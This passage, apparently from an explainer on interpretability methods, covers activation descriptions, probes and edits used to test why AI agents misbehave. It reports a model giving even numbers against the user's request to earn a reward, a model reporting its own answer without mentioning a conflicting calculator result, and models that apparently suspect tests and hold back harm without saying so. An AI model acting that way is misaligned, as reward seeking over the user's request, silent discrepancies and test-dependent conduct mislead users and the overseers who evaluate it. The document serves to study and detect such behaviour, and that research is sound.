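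Researchers used this method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. An ablation of the prompt could show that "vodka" wasn't the cause, but it would not have pointed to the training data.

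The descriptions can also contain invented details, such as names or quotations that appear nowhere in the text, though the general theme is usually right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more if it recurs over several words, and they check it by other means. In one check, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, rebuilt the activation and added the difference to the model. The user had asked for odd numbers, but the model had been giving even ones, which its instructions said would earn a reward. After the edit, it gave odd numbers more often.

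The timing of a description also matters. In another case, a calculator gave Opus 4.6 a wrong answer of 492, and the model reported its own answer of 491 without mentioning the conflict. Deception appeared in the descriptions only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. Similarly, a description of Eastland's concessions is better evidence of a motive if it appears before Oceana chooses the station than after.

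The tools may be better at producing hypotheses than at testing them, which would reconcile these results. CHIVE supplied a hypothesis to test, whereas the investigators of the language switch needed an idea of where to look. Karvonen and colleagues likewise treat causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. They add that most of CHIVE's behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that an attempt to fool a grader might leave clearer signs inside the model.

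A commentary published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the CHIVE announcement, argues that tools for looking inside a model should help most where behavioural tests are hard to run. One example is a model that refrains from serious harm because it suspects a test without saying so. It is hard to build a realistic scenario in which a model could kill someone, and simulated wars have this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such suspicion in transcripts that never mentioned it, and the signs became rarer when they made the scenarios more realistic.

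### An order of work

World changes are the cheapest way to find out whether harm depends on a feature, and internal methods are most useful once there is a specific question for them to answer. A sensible order is:

1. **Run the ablations with placebos.** Suppose the column attacks the market less when the garrison stops reacting. That suggests a coercive agent.
2. **Look inside for alternatives.** Read the value estimate, or a language model's activations, before the agent chooses. A description that keeps returning to fuel supplies, for example, suggests a gain from harm that the experimenter had not listed.
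3. **Fit a probe for the suspected prediction.** Compare it with probes on the observation and on an untrained network, and test it on signs it has not seen.
4. **Edit the prediction in both directions.** Use random and wrong-target edits as controls, play out the battles, and measure navigation and aim.
5. **Predict a new ablation and run it.** If the network seems to rely on ambulances, move them away from a garrison that will stay. The column should attack, and gain nothing by it.

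Steps 1 and 4 will sometimes disagree. If the attacks fall when the garrison stops reacting but not when the experimenter suppresses the agent's prediction of a retreat, the network may hold a second copy of that prediction, or the probe may have found a by-product of it that doesn't affect the attacks. The experimenter should search other layers before rejecting the coercive explanation. If the attacks fall only after the internal edit, the agent may have been unable to see that the garrison had changed, or the edit may have damaged something that the skill tests didn't measure. Repeating the ablation with a visible sign of the garrison's orders would help distinguish these two explanations.
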